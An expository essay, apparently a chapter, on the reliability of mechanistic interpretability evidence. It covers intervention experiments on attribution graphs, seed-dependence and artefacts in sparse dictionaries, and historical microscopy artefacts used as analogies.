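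The swap is better evidence than the suppression. Damaging a language model can change its answer for many reasons, just as disabling one transistor could stop *Donkey Kong*, but very few kinds of damage would make the model name the correct capital of a different state. If the model had only memorised "Austin" as the word that follows this sentence, replacing Texas with California should not have produced "Sacramento".

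Lindsey and colleagues conclude that two-step reasoning through Texas exists alongside a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. A strong enough edit can outweigh the shortcut, so the swap doesn't show how much each route contributes when the model runs unedited.

The experiment also doesn't show that the labels are exact. When Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, they first thought one latent represented sums ending in 5, based on the texts on which it was active. It actually responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Under either label, suppressing the latent should weaken answers ending in 5 on this problem, so the intervention would seem to confirm both. A problem such as 37 + 58 would distinguish them, because its answer also ends in 5 but neither number ends in 6 or 9.

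The strength of the edits is another reason for caution. To change the model's answer, Ameisen and colleagues often had to set latents to negative multiples of their original activity, because setting them to zero was not enough. When they switched on an inactive latent, they often made it much more active than it usually gets. They suspect they have to overcompensate because their edits capture only part of each mechanism. This is plausible, but the transcoder itself never makes a latent's activity negative, so these edits may put the model in a state that no text would produce.

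### Results that the method guarantees

Some of the agreement between graphs and interventions is automatic because of how researchers change a latent that writes to several layers.

The obvious method, adding the change at each layer the latent writes to as the model runs, can count the same effect twice. Suppose a latent writes to layers 2 and 3, and in the original model the activity at layer 2 causes the activity at layer 3. Changing layer 2 already alters layer 3, and the researcher then adds a second change there.

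Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose an intervention layer and calculate what each MLP layer up to that point should output with the latent changed. They fix the outputs at those values and let the model run normally only from the intervention layer onward. They also keep the attention patterns from the unedited run, so the experiment can't show how the change might have redirected the model's attention.

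Because of this, editing one latent can't cause further changes in the MLP layers before the intervention layer. Any change there is the direct effect that the graph already describes. Suppose a Dallas latent contributes 3 to the input of a Texas latent, and everything else contributes 1. If a researcher reverses the sign of the Dallas latent's activity, the graph predicts an input of −3 + 1 = −2, and the Texas latent should become inactive. If the intervention layer is the Texas latent's own layer, the experiment adds up the same contributions, so it must give −2. It would give the same result even if the model never used these latents to find capitals.

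If the graph shows A exciting B, B exciting C, and C promoting a word, suppressing A will suppress B "for free", as Ameisen and colleagues put it, so the informative test is whether C and the word also become weaker. Lindsey and colleagues say this test can fail either because mechanisms missing from the graph overwhelm the predicted effect or because the chain of steps doesn't exist in the model at all. They therefore treat changes in the model's output as their most important evidence. On the Dallas prompt, some of the drop in the Texas latents may have been automatic, depending on the layers involved, but the output "Sacramento" was not.

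### How well the graph predicts in general

The Dallas graph is one of the successes that Lindsey and colleagues chose to publish, so we also need to know how well graphs predict the effects of interventions in general. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on 20 prompts. They ablated every latent in each graph, recorded how much every later latent changed, and compared these changes with the influence the graph assigned to each pair of latents. The Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two lists are ordered and is 1 when the orders are identical, was 0.72.

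The rank correlation is fairly strong. Few pairs had a large influence in the graph and no effect in the experiment, or the reverse. But the correlation doesn't measure whether the predicted sizes were right, and the comparison leaves out whether a latent went up or down. Ameisen and colleagues also fixed MLP outputs up to two layers past each ablated latent, so agreement for the nearest pairs was almost automatic. The correlation for pairs further apart would better indicate whether a long path in a graph is real.

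They also measured mechanistic faithfulness directly by making the same change inside the original model and the local replacement model, then comparing the effects on activations at each later layer. After one layer, the two effects had a cosine of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 have a squared difference of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the replacement model could be getting the size of the effect right and the direction somewhat wrong at that layer.

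The match gets much worse over further layers. The direction gets worse gradually, but the size can be far off, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the local replacement model doesn't recalculate the factors by which the original model rescales its activations. Single-layer transcoders gave similar results for direction.

The published interventions worked even though the replacement model is so inaccurate several layers on, because the experiments required much less accuracy. They usually changed whole groups of latents at once and checked only whether other groups and the output moved in the expected direction. Ameisen and colleagues call this validation "very coarse". A reader can reasonably trust the rough outline of the Dallas graph without trusting the numbers on its edges.

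### Edits that wake a dormant pathway

An intervention can also change the model's answer through a route the model doesn't normally use. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda described how this happens in subspace patching, where a researcher copies only part of an activation from one prompt to another, such as its value along a single direction.

A model with two activations can show the problem. Suppose the first is 1 on prompts of type A and −1 on prompts of type B, but nothing later in the model depends on it. The model's output equals the second activation, which is 0 on both types, so the model doesn't use the difference between A and B.

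Suppose a researcher patches the direction midway between the two activations. The activations are (1, 0) on a type A prompt and (−1, 0) on a type B prompt, a difference of (2, 0). The part of this difference along the midway direction is (1, 1). Adding it to the type B activations gives (0, 1), and the output changes from 0 to 1. The researcher would conclude that this direction carries the difference between A and B and controls the output. But copying both activations in full from the type A prompt gives (1, 0), and the output stays at 0.

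The edit in this example is smaller than the natural difference between the two prompts, so checking the size of the edit would not reveal the problem. The edit works by turning variation in an activation the model doesn't use into a change in one that it uses but that normally stays constant.

Makelov and colleagues found this problem in a language model choosing between two names. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), patching one direction in an MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. Patching the layer's entire activation gave −8%, so the preference did not fall. They found a slightly stronger version when they patched 100 dimensions together, so the problem isn't limited to single directions.

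According to *Whose Effect Is It?*, Wu and others replied that such effects can still be meaningful. The answer depends partly on the researcher's goal. An effect that works through a dormant pathway may be fine for someone who only wants to control the output, but it is misleading for someone who wants to know how the model chooses a name when nobody interferes.

Comparing a partial patch with a full one is a useful check, but it doesn't settle every case. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that a direction Makelov and colleagues regarded as genuine also had a larger effect than patching the whole state. A full patch can have a small effect because it copies several things whose effects cancel out. So a gap between the two patches is a reason to look for a dormant pathway, but it doesn't prove that one exists.

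### Whether a latent's activity predicts its effect

Nobody can run a separate experiment on each of 30 million latents, so researchers usually rank them by how closely their activity goes with some behaviour, then intervene on those near the top. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested whether such rankings predict what an intervention will do. They used dictionaries for four language models, and tasks that included naming capitals, giving antonyms and simple arithmetic.

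In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the top-ranked latent barely changed this probability. Ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though that changed the model's activations only a quarter as much. They picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

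If two activations are always equal and the output depends only on the second, the output will still rise and fall exactly with the first. A researcher who relies on this correlation will predict that raising the first by 1 raises the output by 1, but the output won't change. Observation alone can't reveal the mistake, because the two activations stay equal until somebody intervenes.

Guo and colleagues compared two ways of predicting whether ablating a single latent would raise or lower the probability of the correct answer. A linear probe, which predicts the output from the latent's score at the last token, got the direction right in 17% to 35% of cases, depending on the model. The gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in each activation, got it right in 91% to 97%.

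The probe's figures look worse than guessing because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong. The probe read only the last token, where many of the latents were never active, so it predicted no change for them. A probe that read every token mostly avoided this problem, but it still exaggerated the effects overall.

The gradient takes little compute to calculate and comes from the model itself, so it is a sensible way to choose latents for an experiment. But it is reliable only for fairly small changes. When Guo and colleagues steered latents to five times their highest observed activity, the effect usually differed from the gradient's prediction by more than half. Some of the edits behind published graphs are also unusually strong, so the gradient may not predict their effects well. Nor does the gradient show that a latent is necessary for a behaviour or its only cause,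 as Guo and colleagues acknowledge.

### What a good intervention needs

A researcher should write down the prediction before running the experiment. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before they measured the effects, so they could not rename a latent to fit the result. They had more freedom with other settings. Ameisen and colleagues describe the choice of edit strengths as somewhat ad hoc, and they typically tried several intervention layers and used the one with the largest effect. Picking the best setting can make an effect appear where there is none, as it did with Levine's random numbers, so it would help to choose the strength and layer using some prompts and test them on others.

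An explanation invented after seeing a result can be very convincing and still fail the next test. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the latents for the final 6 in 36 + 59, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 and kept the last digit. A researcher who had run only this test could easily have published that explanation. But by the same reasoning, suppressing the final 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 is 12, and the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn readers not to make too much of such patterns.

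The experiment also needs a control edit of the same size, measured by how far it moves the model's activations. Random directions are a weaker control than other equally active latents, because the model is not very sensitive to many of them. Researchers can also make the same edit in a different place. Lindsey and colleagues did this with a couplet in which Haiku ended the second line with "rabbit". They suppressed latents for "rabbit" and "habit" and activated one for "green", trying each token in turn. The edit affected the final word only at the line break before the second line, where their graph had suggested that the model plans its rhyme. If the edit had worked only because it was strong enough to force "green" into the poem, it should have worked at other tokens too.

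Finally, the experiment needs a possible outcome that would contradict the prediction, so a result that constrained patching guarantees doesn't count. On the Dallas prompt, the California latents might simply promote the word "Sacramento". A researcher could test this by asking for the largest city in the state containing Dallas and making the same swap. The model should answer "Los Angeles" if the latents represent the state, but "Sacramento" if they only promote that word.

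## Looking again with a different tool

Electron micrographs of blood platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot, show small dots. Biologists call them dense bodies, which means only that they show up under an electron microscope without staining. The dots move and change in density as cells develop or become diseased, so biologists guessed that they were important to the blood. But they could also have been artefacts of the electron microscope. In *Microscopes*, Hacking describes how his mentor Richard Skaer set out to prove that they were artefacts.

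A good light microscope resolves about as much detail as a low-powered electron microscope, so real dots might show up in both. The experimenters mounted slices of platelets on the kind of lettered metal grid Hacking described in his reply to van Fraassen, and took electron micrographs. They then chose the specimens with the most striking arrangements of dots and prepared them for a fluorescence microscope, which records light that a dye gives off. They used the letters to find the same part of the same cell. The dots were in the same places, and Skaer knew within five minutes of examining the pictures that he had been wrong.

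Hacking calls the reasoning an argument from coincidence. Electron transmission and fluorescence have almost nothing in common, so it would be "a preposterous coincidence" if both kept producing the same false pattern. The argument doesn't require a theory of what dense bodies are, but it assumes that the two processes would not produce the same errors.

The grid makes the argument much stronger because it lets people compare exact positions. If two instruments each produced three false dots at random among 100 possible positions, all three would match about once in 160,000 tries. Agreement that a cell contains "some dots" would be much weaker evidence.

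Hacking admits that such agreement is not conclusive. He takes it only as evidence that the electron microscope did not produce what both pictures show. Because both pictures came from the same slices, the slicing could still have produced it.

### When two errors count as one

Suppose two tools each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, gives the general rule that *m* independent methods, each wrong with probability *p*, are all wrong with probability *p*ᵐ. A third such tool would reduce the figure to 0.1%.

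Now suppose that 8 percentage points of each tool's 10% error rate come from a shared cause that makes both tools wrong whenever it occurs. In the other 92% of cases, each tool errs about 2.2% of the time, so independent errors make both wrong in only about 0.04% of all cases. In total, both tools are wrong about 8% of the time, and adding more tools with the same weakness can't bring the chance that all of them are wrong below 8%.

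Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, measure the gain with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Each of the two tools has a ratio of 0.9/0.1, or 9. If their errors are independent whether or not the hypothesis is true, the ratios multiply to 81. With the shared cause, the ratio for both together is only about 0.88/0.08, or 11. If a latent starts with a 10% chance of matching a feature, one favourable report raises this to 50%. A second favourable report raises it to 90% if the errors are independent, but only to 55% with the shared cause.

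Philosophers have tried to say what makes two techniques independent. Hacking asks for unrelated physics. Culp, who had defended arguments from agreement in a debate about the mesosome, a supposed bacterial structure, required that the techniques not all rely on the same theoretical assumptions to interpret their raw data. Wimsatt asks for at least partial independence and warns that scientists often assume it on little evidence. Stegenga and Menon sensibly add that sharing a theory as well established as wave optics does little harm. The danger comes from sharing an assumption that could easily be false.

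A dispute from 1944 shows how hard it can be to avoid a shared step. Oswald Avery and two colleagues argued that DNA was the substance that could turn harmless pneumococcus bacteria into virulent ones. They had six kinds of evidence, including the substance's chemical composition, molecular weight and response to various enzymes. Critics replied that all six tests used material purified in the same way. That material could have contained up to 5% protein without the chemical tests of the time detecting it, and the protein might have been the real cause. Biologists now accept that Avery was right, but the objection was fair, because a single flaw in the purification could have made all six results misleading.

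Using unrelated techniques isn't always enough, either. In an invented example from Stegenga and Menon, half the suspects in a murder come from La Jolla, and the murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Among the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond, compared with 40% of the others, and the figures for type A blood are the same. Each clue alone therefore raises the chance that the murderer is from La Jolla to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the chance to a third. Stegenga and Menon concede that the example is contrived, but it shows why a researcher needs to know how often two results occur together when the hypothesis is false. Running both tools on the same blanks is a way to find out, because it would show how often both give false positives together.

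### What each second look shares

Researchers who doubt a latent can check it again in several ways. The table lists them roughly in order of how much they share with the original dictionary, from most to least.

| Second look | What it shares with the first |
|---|---|
| The same type of dictionary with another random seed | The activations, the training text, the objective and usually the labelling method |
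| Another type of dictionary | The activations, the text, and the assumption that activations are sums of a few directions |
| A supervised probe | The activations, the text, and usually the assumption that a property is a direction |
| A language model that describes activations in words | The activations, and often the same expectations about what a label should say |
| Analysis of the weights | The model, and the latent's direction if the analysis starts from one |
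| Behaviour alone | The model |

Changing the type of dictionary can expose errors caused by a particular sparsity penalty. For example, single-layer transcoders showed verb latents for Gemma's software licence that a cross-layer transcoder had omitted. Another cross-layer transcoder with a new seed might well have omitted them too, because it would have been trained with the same penalty.

A supervised probe doesn't use a sparsity penalty, because it starts from a property the researcher has named. But it uses the same activations as the dictionary, and both tools can succeed on networks with random weights. So if a probe and a latent give the same result for Texas, that is weak evidence that the model learned the concept or uses it.

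An activation oracle is a language model trained to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them. It is trained differently from a dictionary, but it may work out what the text was about and then give the most natural answer, much as people do when they label latents. For example, an oracle could mistake Haiku's addition latent for one that represents sums ending in 5, as the researchers who studied it first did. Agreement between a label and an oracle is therefore most persuasive when nobody would have guessed the answer from the text.

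A researcher can analyze the weights without any text, for example by multiplying the direction a latent writes by the model's output weights to see which words the latent directly promotes. An odd choice of training text can't distort that calculation, though it may already have distorted the direction. Other descriptions don't use directions as their units. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions studies from the 1990s of recurrent networks, which read a sentence one piece at a time. These studies grouped the networks' activations into a set of states and described the network as a machine that moves between them.

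A test of the model's behaviour doesn't rely on any of the dictionary's assumptions. If a model finds the state capital for Dallas by first finding the state, then when it puts a town in the wrong state, it should tend to name that state's capital. A researcher could look for such towns by asking the model which state each one is in. If the model had only memorised pairs of towns and capitals, the two mistakes would not be expected to occur together. But this test can't show whether the model has one Texas latent or five. Independent checks tend to have this limit because two methods with little in common can usually test only coarse claims.

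### The same dictionary with another seed

A random seed determines the random numbers that training starts from. To find out how much the seed matters, Paulo and Belrose (2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*) trained two TopK dictionaries with about 32,000 latents each on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M. They used the same text in the same order and changed only the seed.

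They then paired each latent in one dictionary with exactly one in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine. They did this once for the directions the latents detect and once for the directions they write. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7. By this standard, the dictionaries shared only 42% of their latents. For Llama 3 8B dictionaries with 131,000 latents, the figure was 30%.

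Some of the unshared latents were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting when it was active. Its closest match in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words. Someone who had trained only the second dictionary might never have known that the first latent could exist.

The result conflicted with *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), which had reported that its training runs were robust to the seed. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier studies used smaller dictionaries of an older type, trained with a penalty on the sum of the latents' activities. They also found more overlap between runs with that type than with TopK.

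With many more seeds, researchers can identify which latents recur. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries, each with about 16,000 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs, but 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of the runs, while about 10% recurred in at most 5%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier 42%, because the model and dictionary were different and the matching rule compared only the directions that latents write.

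The latents that recur also matter more to the reconstruction. Removing a number of them damaged it much more than removing four times as many of the unstable ones. The unstable latents were active less often, and their labels more often described fragments of words. As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply, even though many automatic labels still scored well. Recurrence is therefore worth measuring, because it distinguished the trained model from the random one where automatic labelling had failed to.

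### Agreement that the model did not cause

A latent can recur across seeds and still be an artefact. In the same GPT-2 experiments, the most stable dictionaries were again of the older type. Only 0.3% of their latents were unstable, compared with about 10% for TopK at a similar sparsity, but they explained less of the variance (0.83 compared with 0.89). Their penalty can also favour merging two properties that often occur together. If this happens in one run, it will probably happen in every run, so the merged latent will look highly reproducible.

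Two dictionaries may also agree because they started from the same random seed. Other researchers had matched latents across neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, using a public collection of dictionaries called Gemma Scope. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every dictionary in the collection had the same seed, and they think the good matches probably depended on that shared seed.

Something similar may have affected *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026), which compared dictionaries trained on different amounts of text. In two of its three example pairs, the matched latents have the same position in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely if the runs had started from unrelated random directions.

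Shared text is harder to rule out as a cause of agreement. If a software licence appears thousands of times in the training text, giving it a latent will reduce the dictionary's error with any seed, whether or not the model treats the licence as a unit. Paulo and Belrose kept the text and its order fixed, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. This was the right way to isolate the effect of the seed, but it means their figures can't show how much agreement comes from the text. Training two dictionaries on different kinds of text, such as news and fiction, would help, as long as the comparison included only latents that are active on both kinds.

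The amount of training text matters. Ghosh and colleagues trained BatchTopK dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and compared them with one trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of latents met the strict test for a match after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Yet at 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already fairly close to the reference dictionary's. Two dictionaries can therefore reconstruct similarly well while containing mostly different latents.

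### What disagreement between seeds means

Two seeds may give different latents because neither set corresponds to anything in the model. This remains possible for the unstable latents, but it is hard to believe of those that recur, because removing them does so much damage and so few latents recur when the weights are random.

Another possibility is that the model has more features than one dictionary can hold, and each run finds a different selection. Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries and found that about 35% of latents appeared in only one. If every feature were equally easy to find, that figure would be about 1%. Two runs that share 42% of their latents would each be finding 42% of the features, so the chance of a latent being absent from all eight other runs would be 0.58⁸. Some features must therefore be much easier to find than others, or many latents must not come from a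 fixed list.

A third explanation is that several sets of latents describe the activations equally well. Suppose a model represents the time of year as a point on a circle. One dictionary could have three latents pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another could have them at 60, 180 and 300. Each can rebuild every point on the circle exactly, with no more than two latents active. The closest pairs have a cosine of 0.5, so no pair would count as a match at a threshold of 0.7. If all times of year are equally common, the activations give no reason to prefer either set.

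Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for something like this in GPT-2. The unstable latents from one run occupied nearly the same region of the activation space as those from another, even though the individual directions differed. The region's effective dimension is about 60% of the whole space's, so a good part of any random direction would fall inside it. But one run's region fitted another run's unstable latents almost as well as it fitted its own.

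Gerasimov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 80 features spread out and 20 confined to a single plane. The dictionaries found the 80 spread-out features in almost every run, while latents for the other 20 recurred in only about a quarter of runs. Those 20 features were built into the data, but the directions the dictionaries learned for them varied between runs. Disagreement between seeds therefore doesn't prove that there was nothing to find. The researchers don't claim that every unstable latent in a language model arises this way.

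The stitching method that Leask and colleagues used to compare dictionary sizes could help separate the second and third explanations. A researcher would add the unmatched latents from one run to the other run's dictionary. Better reconstructions would suggest that this dictionary had missed those features, while worse reconstructions would suggest that it had only divided the same region differently. The answer may well differ between groups of latents.

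Dictionaries trained from different seeds may also disagree because training sometimes stops at a poor solution. Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries converge on the same latents as the amount of training data grows, but only under certain conditions. Two of the conditions are that training approaches the best solution and that the latents are identifiable, meaning that all the best solutions contain the same ones. If one seed reaches a clearly lower loss than another, poor training explains at least part of the difference. If many seeds reach the same loss with different latents, a lack of identifiability becomes more likely.

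More training can't solve a lack of identifiability, and interventions may not either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough to search exhaustively. They found many subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and several valid interpretations of each. They also tested two different algorithms by changing the network's internal values and checking that its output changed as the algorithm required. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in more than one place in the network.

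These experiments didn't involve dictionaries, and XOR has only four possible inputs, which gives a researcher few chances to tell two explanations apart. A language model accepts vastly more inputs, so researchers can run more tests, but it also has vastly more parts in which they could find a match.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers may not need a unique explanation if they only want to predict or control a model. Two dictionaries could split Texas into different latents and both let a researcher change the model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". That would support the claim that the model represents Texas and uses it to find the capital, but not that it has a separate unit for Texan law and government, unless that latent also appeared with other seeds and in dictionaries trained on other text.

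## Artefacts taken for discoveries, and how they were exposed

Two dictionaries can agree because they share an error, so a researcher comparing them needs some idea of which errors to expect, and past mistakes can provide it.

WashU's *One researcher's artifact is another's result* explains how the philosopher Carl Craver and the anthropologist Talia Dan-Cohen define an experimental artefact. The definition has a causal part, which is that something disrupts the usual connection between the data and the thing being studied. It also has a pragmatic part, which is that whether the disruption counts as a fault depends on what the researcher wants to know. For example, kidney stones produce sparkles on a sonogram that don't exist in the kidney. An anatomist should ignore the sparkles, but a doctor can use them to look for stones.

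According to the philosopher Uljana Feest, an artefact occurs when one of the researcher's background assumptions is false and the data therefore don't serve their purpose. This definition fits sparse dictionaries well, because the program can do its arithmetic correctly while the reader is wrong about what the output means. The causal definition is more useful for tracking down a fault, because with it the researcher looks for the step where the disruption enters, which may be in the instrument, the preparation of the material, or the person who reads the result.

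### Globules, and latents with hidden exceptions

In 1823 the French zoologist Henri Milne-Edwards reported that very different animal tissues all consisted of tiny globules, about 1/300 of a millimetre across. Because the globules were so uniform, they looked like a universal building block. But an uncorrected lens spreads the light from any small point into a round patch whose size depends largely on the lens, so we would expect uniform globules if the lens had produced them.

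In 1827 Joseph Jackson Lister and the physician Thomas Hodgkin examined tissues through one of the new achromatic microscopes. In muscle they saw fibres with fine stripes across them, and no globules. According to *Microscopes*, serious debate about whether globules were real continued into the 1860s. Tissues do contain small round objects, such as nuclei and droplets of fat, which may have made it harder to give up the false globules.

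Training a sparse dictionary can also introduce artefacts. In 2024, David Chanin and colleagues described feature absorption, in which a latent for a general property is inactive on cases that a more specific latent covers. They studied first letters and found a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S but was inactive on "short", which had its own latent. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a maths latent that fails to activate on algebra because an algebra latent activates instead.

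Training favours this because of the sparsity penalty. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and that "short" makes up 5% of the S-words in the training text, with "snake" standing for the rest. The dictionary can represent the two properties with separate latents, or it can point the "short" latent midway between the two directions so that it also supplies the S part.

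| Dictionary | Active on "snake" | Active on "short" | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | S latent at 1 | S latent at 1, "short" latent at 1 | 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 1.05 |
| Absorbed | S latent at 1 | "short" latent at √2 | 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 1.41 = 1.02 |

Both dictionaries rebuild the activations perfectly, so training favours the one with the lower penalty. A user who looks up the S latent will see only words starting with S and label it correctly, but will see no sign of the exception. Interventions can mislead the user too. Suppressing the S latent while the model spells "short" will have no effect, because the latent was already inactive, and the user may conclude that the model spells this word in some special way.

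Chanin and colleagues could expose the exceptions because anyone can check which letter a word starts with. They trained a simple classifier for each first letter to find its direction, then listed the words that the classifier got right but the latent missed. For these words, they looked for another latent whose direction contained the missing part, and checked that ablating it affected the model's spelling. Changing the size or sparsity of the dictionary didn't solve the problem.

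The exceptions don't always follow a sensible boundary. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "incoherent splitting" for cases where two latents divide a concept for no apparent reason, such as each activating on some mathematical words. Each latent looks fine alone, so people can find the fault only by comparing them.

Matryoshka dictionaries have much less absorption, but in 2025 Chanin and colleagues reported that they are more prone to a different fault, in which a latent mixes in parts of other features that often occur with its own. *When remediating one artifact results in another* (2024) describes a similar problem in brain imaging, and explains that a correction changes the whole experimental arrangement and can affect more than the fault it targets. Researchers who change a dictionary's training to remove one artefact should therefore repeat their other tests.

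### Latents that only one model seemed to have

Companies usually train a base model to predict text, then tune it to behave as a chat assistant. To find out what the tuning adds, researchers can train a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary that describes both models together. Each latent in the dictionary has one activity but two directions, one for rebuilding the base model's activations and one for the chat model's. If the base direction is near zero in length, the latent appears to represent something that only the chat model has.

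In 2025 Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues showed that many of these apparently unique latents came from the sparsity penalty. The penalty multiplies a latent's activity by the combined length of its two directions, so any added length increases the penalty. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model, the latent's activity is 1, and the penalty is 0.4 per unit of length. Leaving the concept out of the base reconstruction adds a squared error of 0.15², or about 0.02. Including it in full removes that error but adds a penalty of 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06, and including part of it also gives a higher total loss than leaving it out. Training therefore shrinks the base direction to zero, even though the concept is in both models.

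A concept can also look unique to the chat model because the crosscoder describes it with one latent there and with a combination of other latents in the base model. Minder and colleagues tested for both faults by measuring how much each supposedly unique direction could help explain the base model's activations. If it helped about as much as in the chat model, the latent wasn't unique. They then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which doesn't penalise length, and found far fewer false cases. The latents that passed the test included some related to refusing requests and to false information, which chat tuning could plausibly produce.

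Researchers can run this test without deciding what chat tuning ought to add. A researcher who judged the latents by their labels would probably have accepted many of the false ones, because a concept that suits a chat assistant may already have been in the base model.

### Membranes that appeared with the fixative

Biologists often used osmium tetroxide to preserve bacteria for the electron microscope. In slices of these bacteria they saw mesosomes, which looked like small bags or coils of membrane inside the cell. *Mesosomes and Scientific Methodology* (Hudson, 2003) dates their discovery to the 1950s and 1960s and its retraction to the late 1970s and early 1980s.

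Researchers had good reasons to believe in mesosomes. The structures had a definite shape, researchers in many laboratories saw them, and they seemed to help explain how bacteria divide their DNA between daughter cells. A leading model of that process included a connection between the DNA and the plasma membrane, which encloses the cell's contents, and mesosomes often touched both. *Mesosomes in Escherichia coli* (Pontefract, Bergeron and Thatcher, 1969) proposed that two mesosomes, one towards each end of the cell, divided the nucleus.

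Around 1967 the Dutch microscopist Nanne Nanninga began to study bacteria by freeze-fracture, in which cells are frozen and cracked open, and a replica is made of the broken surface. He could see mesosomes in cells treated with osmium before freezing, but concluded that they were absent from cells frozen directly. In *Molecular Cytology of ‘Little Animals’*, he recalls that conference audiences reacted with disbelief and sometimes open hostility. He softened the end of his 1971 paper to a warning that "some care is needed in drawing conclusions".

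The comparison was strong because Nanninga used the same kind of microscope and the same freezing in both cases, and changed only one step. But it doesn't prove that the osmium made the mesosomes, because the osmium could instead have preserved or revealed something that freeze-fracture alone failed to show. For example, the nucleoid, the region that holds a bacterium's DNA, certainly exists, but it was also hard to make out in his images of the same cells.

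Other experiments addressed this doubt. When researchers varied the chemical fixation, the mesosomes varied with it. Others froze bacteria in water so quickly that they needed no fixative, and saw the ordinary membranes clearly but no mesosomes. Mesosomes then appeared in large numbers during osmium fixation. A method that shows a cell's other membranes should also show its mesosomes, so their absence from the frozen cells is informative in a way that the faint nucleoid was not.

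### Which reasoning settled the matter

Philosophers have used the mesosome to test whether agreement between different techniques is a good guide to what is real. Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that it is not. As *Defending Robustness* (1994) summarises his case, electron microscopists spent 15 years preparing bacteria in various ways and taking the results as support for mesosomes. He also claimed that they judged experiments by their results, as Harry Collins said of the physicists who argued over gravitational waves.

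In *Defending Robustness*, Sylvia Culp replied that a more complete reading of the literature favours agreement between procedures. She argued that the more robust body of data was eventually against mesosomes, and that microscopists used this as a reason to reject them. Hudson (1999), in *Mesosomes*, disagreed and called what microscopists actually did "reliable process reasoning", meaning that they asked whether a particular procedure could be trusted and didn't count how many procedures agreed. In *The Relevance of History to Philosophy of Science*, Hudson (2006) adds that scientists mostly don't try to confirm data with physically different methods, though many philosophers think they should.

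Some scientists clearly do compare techniques, since Richard Skaer checked the dots in blood platelets with a fluorescence microscope. But Hudson's account fits Nanninga's experiment better than Culp's account does. A microscopist in 1965 who simply counted the techniques that showed mesosomes would have accepted them, and Culp's more robust body of data did not yet exist. Nanninga could test the effect of fixation directly by comparing cells with and without osmium. This comparison is also easy to copy in interpretability, where a researcher can change one choice in the preparation and hold everything else fixed.

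Biologists have since found that mesosomes, like the sparkles on a sonogram, can be informative even though they are artefacts. *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont* reports that mesosome-like structures were common in bacteria grown with a toxin called diaphorin but not conspicuous in those grown without it. The chemical fixation may well have produced the structures, but the difference between the two groups still suggests that the toxin had damaged the membranes.

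### A neuron whose meaning depended on the texts

For a neuron or a latent, preparation means choosing which texts to search for examples. In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues at Google showed how much this choice can matter. They searched several collections, including Wikipedia, books and questions from a website, for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in the language model BERT. A neuron's top sentences from one collection often had an obvious theme, but those from another could have a different, equally obvious one. Someone who had used only one collection would have labelled the neuron confidently and had no reason to doubt the label.

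If a neuron responds to a broad or complicated pattern, the sentences that match it best in a set of questions may all be about one topic, partly because the set contains only certain kinds of sentence.

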